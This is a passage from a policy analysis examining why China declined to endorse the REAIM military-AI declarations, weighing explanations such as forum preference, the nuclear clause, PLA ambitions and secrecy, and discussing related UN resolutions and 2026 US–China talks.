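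Li also said that China would advance military "intelligentization", the term that its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, use for rebuilding their forces and command around AI. According to Li, China would do so without entering an arms race and would "maintain policy transparency". Li's statement on transparency is broadly compatible with the Pathways, which encourages governments to share appropriate information about their policies.

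### Whether the declarations still matter

The low number of endorsements prompted a dispute about the value of such texts. In RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), Harjani and Mei Ching Liu argue that REAIM has not necessarily lost its relevance, and that the middle powers that started it can keep it going without Beijing or Washington. They treat endorsements as a measure of support for limits on military AI and are concerned that the number has fallen. They think a fourth summit should concentrate on putting safeguards into practice instead of producing another document. Jin Liang of Beijing Daily was more dismissive, writing in an article about why China and the United States stayed out that both saw the text as incomplete and of limited value to sign.

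China's record suggests that REAIM endorsements are not a very accurate measure of how many states accept the general principles. A government can decline to endorse a REAIM text and still support a UN resolution with many of the same principles, as China did in both 2024 and 2025, so counting only endorsements gives too low a number. The 167 votes for resolution 80/58 overstate agreement, because that resolution asked governments for little more than further talks.

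The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions to bring ideas from the REAIM summits to more countries. For this reason, Harjani and Liu call it misleading to suggest, as some observers have, that the UN process is drawing states away from REAIM. But China has used the UN process as an alternative, supporting the resolutions while declining to endorse the summit texts.

China's absence matters more for some measures than for others. The Netherlands, for example, can test its systems properly and train its officers whether or not China does the same. But an arrangement for crisis communication is useful only if the countries likely to be involved in a crisis take part. China and the United States have begun to address crisis communication between themselves.

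### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and China and the United States agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced it on 25 September and Chinese state media confirmed it the next day, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Because this was a separate item, it is unclear whether the AI channel would cover an incident involving the armed forces.

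The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to use the term.

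Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, shows that he described it in more than one way. In one version, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. Only the first would clearly cover a decision to fire on a single vehicle.

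Beijing's official readout does not confirm either version. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, published by the state news agency Xinhua, Yang and Wang (2026) report Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. They mention no agreement on military decisions. They report that Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence", but in their account Xi refers only to "artificial intelligence".

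The Lima statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is much narrower than what Bessent described. But both governments affirmed it, and other states could quote its wording, as the General Assembly did in resolution 80/23. The Shenzhen understanding has no comparable text. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

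## Explanations of the refusal, tested against the record

Beijing gave no reason in September 2024 for withholding support from the Blueprint, so every explanation is an inference. Analysts have pointed to the forum, the nuclear clause and the ambitions of China's armed forces. Another possibility is that the texts became too detailed for a secretive military. Any explanation has to account for both China's endorsement in The Hague and its refusal in Seoul, and should fit what China did afterwards.

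### A preference for rules made at the UN

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada linked the refusal to China's preference for UN-led frameworks over agreements it sees as Western-dominated. In July 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity. The Foundation suggested that Beijing may have felt it was already playing a larger role in creating global norms.

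In *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) trace China's diplomacy partly to a fear of containment. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted China's access to advanced semiconductors since October 2022, and Washington has encouraged "like-minded" governments to work together on AI. The Netherlands is also one of REAIM's two founders. Xiao (2025) writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, that China regards the American controls as an effort to preserve US hegemony. Xiao wants China and the United States to promote AI governance under the UN.

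Official documents express a similar preference. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the UN a "pivotal role" in governing outer space, cyberspace and AI. It added that exclusive rules written by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universally accepted norms. China (2025) called the CCW's role "irreplaceable" in a working paper for the convention's members that same month.

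The choice of forum does not by itself explain which texts China supports. China voted for both UN resolutions on military AI and declined to endorse the summit texts of 2024 and 2026, which fits this explanation. But it abstained on the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and on nuclear command.

China's 2023 endorsement in The Hague is harder to explain. REAIM was already outside the UN, had the same two founders, and had already excluded Russia. American chip controls were four months old. By 2024 the hosts were more varied, with Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom joining.

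A grudge against the Netherlands is an unlikely reason for the refusal. Relations worsened between the summits when the Dutch government, under American pressure, restricted exports by ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips. But three months after Seoul, China supported a UN resolution that the Dutch had put forward. More plausibly, Beijing saw little harm in a single summit declaration and became wary when the organisers began producing a series of them outside the UN, though no Chinese official has said this.

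### The nuclear clause

GZERO Media discussed the refusal alongside the White House's earlier disclosure that China would not commit to keeping nuclear decisions under human control. Xi's agreement to the Lima statement two months after the refusal is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that Beijing accepts no outside commitments on its nuclear forces.

Beijing is evidently willing to make promises about its nuclear weapons, at least when it has proposed or negotiated the wording. According to the white paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty in 1994 under which none would use nuclear weapons first. China called for such a treaty again in July 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. It also promises unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none.

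These promises concern when a government may use its weapons, not the systems that detect an attack or carry orders, which the Blueprint's clause did cover. A narrower version of the explanation therefore remains possible, in which Beijing will promise that a human makes the decision but will not accept outside principles for its warning and command systems.

The first half of that version is well supported. In testimony to a US congressional commission, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) expected China to hesitate before using AI for strategic decisions, because the technology was immature and Chinese leaders insist on tight political control of nuclear weapons. On this account, Beijing gave up little by making the Lima promise, which described what the leadership already wanted.

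There is less evidence for the second half. Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* includes nuclear command, control and communications among the military uses of AI that interest China. That interest gives China a reason to avoid restrictions, but it does not show that China has deployed such systems or that the Blueprint would have affected them.

Some Chinese scholars are open to a broader agreement with Washington. Xiao calls the Xi–Biden understanding a "valuable precedent". Jiang, of Fudan University, goes further in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, recommending that the two leaders reaffirm human control and that their governments explore a promise not to attack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command networks. Jiang also suggests exploring a ban on unmanned platforms that carry nuclear weapons. These are personal proposals,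 but they show that a Chinese expert can publicly treat command systems as a subject for negotiation between nuclear powers. Beijing might therefore have objected less to the subject than to settling it at a summit where most participants had no nuclear weapons.

The Blueprint's nuclear clause may have been reason enough for China to refuse that text, but it cannot explain why China also did not endorse the 2026 Pathways to Action, which had no nuclear clause.

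### Freedom to build military AI

According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, some observers suspect that China wants to bring AI into its armed forces as fast as possible to compete with the United States. American restrictions have made advanced chips harder to obtain, and the Foundation argues that this makes Beijing more cautious about any framework that could slow it further.

The PLA clearly has ambitions for military AI. Stokes describes three stages in its modernization: mechanization provides modern equipment, informatization connects it through networks, and intelligentization adds AI and other new technologies. In 2020 China set a goal of speeding up all three together by 2027. The PLA expects to need AI because it plans to defeat opponents by attacking the links between their forces, such as satellites, communications and supply systems. Finding those weak points during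 a battle requires processing more information than people can handle.

Chinese military writers often present military AI as a race in which China is behind. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, found that they mentioned the United States more often than all other countries combined. Most of the articles called for China to catch up. In 2016, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University warned that a country that falls behind in intelligentization may never recover, because a war may not leave it enough time.

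*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, by Bresnick (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to examine what the PLA lacked. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the articles, and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. The writers complained of poor data, vulnerable networks, weak technical standards, and inadequate sensors and testing. Several pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face.

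Many of these writers also worried that unreliable AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack China's own troops. The articles are several years old and do not represent official policy, but they show that the wish to catch up existed alongside concerns that appear in both REAIM texts.

For a later CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, the years of the two summits. In some of them, the PLA sought software to predict political events from news and social media, tools to find American ships and submarines, or tools to combine intelligence from several sources about a target. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

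Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. They had no access to classified documents and could not tell whether the PLA adopted anything the projects produced.

The requests begin in January 2023, a month before China endorsed the Call to Action, so the PLA was already pursuing AI for many uses by then. That ambition alone cannot explain why Beijing declined the Blueprint. Something in the Blueprint would have had to threaten that ambition more than the Call did.

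### Whether AI may replace commanders

Human control over decisions is one possible explanation for the refusal, because the PLA has a particular reason to want machines involved. Probasco and colleagues report that it sees decision-support software as a remedy for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) reports that PLA researchers are interested in an AI "command brain", although they regard it as distant and worry about bias, reliability and political risk. Nouwens adds that continued corruption among senior officers could lead the leadership to seek such a system as protection against disloyalty.

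The question became more pressing in January 2026, when the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two of China's most senior generals. That left only one of the six members Xi had appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the purges and the turn to AI both happened because Xi does not fully trust the army's competence.

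Official language has not moved in that direction. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles in the PLA Daily, the Commission's newspaper. In 2018, 45 of them stated that a human commander makes the final decision in operations using AI. In 2025, 153 did, a 3.4-fold increase, while the paper's coverage of AI grew 2.6-fold. A defence ministry spokesperson repeated in March 2026 that relevant weapon systems must remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

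Lim's keyword count shows how often the government's military newspaper repeats a position, but not what officers believe or how they will use the software. Still, a government that publishes this position so often would have had little trouble endorsing the Blueprint's mild language on the human role.

### How much a non-binding text restrains

The main objection to the military explanation is that the Blueprint restrained very little. It was non-binding, required no inspections and allowed research to continue. The United States endorsed it while using its own AI decision-support software, such as the Maven Smart System.

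*AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (Seow, 2026), a report on a workshop in Singapore, summarises remarks by Zhang Qiaochu of the European University Institute. Zhang said that China first expressed support for binding commitments on AI, but competition with the United States made it fear that such rules would constrain its military, and it now prefers non-binding or flexible arrangements. The Blueprint was both non-binding and flexible, so this preference should have made it easier for China to endorse.

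Zhang also described a division within the government that might help to explain the refusal. The foreign ministry wants China to look like a responsible power, while the defence ministry is reluctant to discuss arms control for military AI at all. Both ministries could accept a general text such as the Call to Action, but they might not both accept a more detailed one. No public record shows which ministry decided in 2023 or 2024, or whether the two disagreed about the Blueprint.

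Concern about military freedom probably mattered, but it can explain China's choices only in combination with an objection to the forum or to particular clauses. Beijing may have worried that governments would turn soft principles into expectations and then into law, but they could do the same with the UN resolutions that China supported.

### Detail and disclosure

The Blueprint mentioned legal reviews, testing, national oversight and confidence-building measures. A military that keeps its programmes secret might find these harder to accept than a statement that humans remain responsible. Stokes warned seven months before the Seoul summit that China offered little transparency about its military modernisation, including AI.

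This explanation fits China's choices among summit texts and similar declarations better than the others. China endorsed the general Call to Action but not the American Political Declaration, the Blueprint or the Pathways, which were all more detailed. It also voted for UN resolutions that called for little beyond further discussion.

However, China recommends some of the same practices. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated its call for risk-based testing in its April 2025 submission to the UN. The November 2025 white paper adds quality control and procedures for responding to risks. The writers in Bresnick's study wanted more testing because they thought it would make weapons work better. Beijing is therefore unlikely to have objected to testing itself.

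An opponent could use information that China shares about its military systems, but the Blueprint only encouraged confidence-building and left each state to decide what to disclose. China has also accepted far more intrusive measures under the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the white paper, international inspectors had made 701 visits to Chinese sites under the convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them to civilian industrial facilities. Nearly every country has joined that convention, so China may tolerate openness when the same obligations apply to its rivals.

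### The Beijing Daily account

Jin Liang's article in Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, gave reasons for China's 2026 refusal to endorse the A Coruña text, not for its 2024 refusal in Seoul. Geopolitechs summarised the article in English. The article is commentary, and neither the foreign ministry's statement on A Coruña nor its statements about Seoul give these reasons.

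Jin argued that terms such as "responsible use" were vague and that the text did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that had developed military AI first. In Jin's view, Beijing feared that the framework would make Western dominance permanent, and it needed room for its own research and deployment while it caught up. Jin also thought that secrecy would make any rules hard to verify, so each side would suspect the other of breaking them.

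Much of this supports the military explanation, and the point about secrecy supports the disclosure explanation. But Jin's complaint that the principles were too vague to address real dangers is almost the opposite of the claim that China found the texts too specific. The two are compatible if Beijing's concern is who interprets the words, since a government that distrusts the organisers might dislike an undefined standard of "responsible use" that others could apply selectively. Jin did not make this argument explicitly, and the Call to Action that China endorsed had used the word "responsible" just as loosely.

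### China's definition of unacceptable weapons

China's position on autonomous weapons shows that it can be very specific when it writes the text itself. In 2022 it proposed to the CCW's expert group that states distinguish "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. It listed five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
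- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings by itself and expands what it can do.

Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the Geneva talks, described the five conditions as a package. If a weapon must meet all of them to be unacceptable, very few weapons are. A drone that finds and destroys vehicles without asking anyone would fall outside the category if its operator could call it back, because it would not meet the third condition, even though it chooses whom to kill. Few armed forces would want a weapon that met all five, since they could neither stop it nor direct it at the enemy.

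Highly autonomous weapons could be acceptable to China if they were always under human control, but China did not say how much control that required. Stokes calls the official policy ambiguous and notes that it leaves China free to develop and field such weapons as the technology matures. The ambiguity could be deliberate, because it allows Beijing to support a ban in principle while giving up almost nothing.

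Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality, which could leave non-lethal autonomous weapons outside the rules. China defended its five features in reply. In its proposal, China also described the list as open to additions and said the classification would not hamper further discussion of how to define these weapons. This answers the charge that China wanted to end the debate on definitions, but states would still have to agree on any addition before the category widened.

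The proposal weakens the idea that China avoids detail in general. China seems more willing to accept detail when it controls the wording and the result leaves its military options open. It had less control over the wording of the Blueprint. Governments could have sought changes during the drafting, but no published account shows whether China did.

### Whether China reversed its position

One explanation is that China applied the same standard at both summits, but the two texts contained different requests. DW gave some support for this, describing the 2023 text as a "modest" call to action and noting the details that the organisers had since added. Headlines in September 2024 instead presented the refusal as a change of course.

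China's behaviour in The Hague, where it endorsed the Call to Action but not the more detailed American declaration, supports this view. Its stated principles have also changed little. In June 2026, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), Shen told UN talks in Geneva that weapon systems should remain under human control and that rules should rest on consensus. China said much the same in its 2021 position paper.

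There are two reasons for caution. Endorsing the Blueprint required only a little more than endorsing the Call, since endorsers mainly agreed to keep talking. And if Zhang is right that rivalry with the United States has reduced China's support for binding rules, at least part of China's policy has changed, even though its public principles have not.

The organisers have not offered a new summit text as general as the Call to Action since 2023. If they did, China would be expected to endorse it, assuming its standard has stayed the same. If China declined, the forum or a change in policy would become the more likely explanation for its 2024 refusal.
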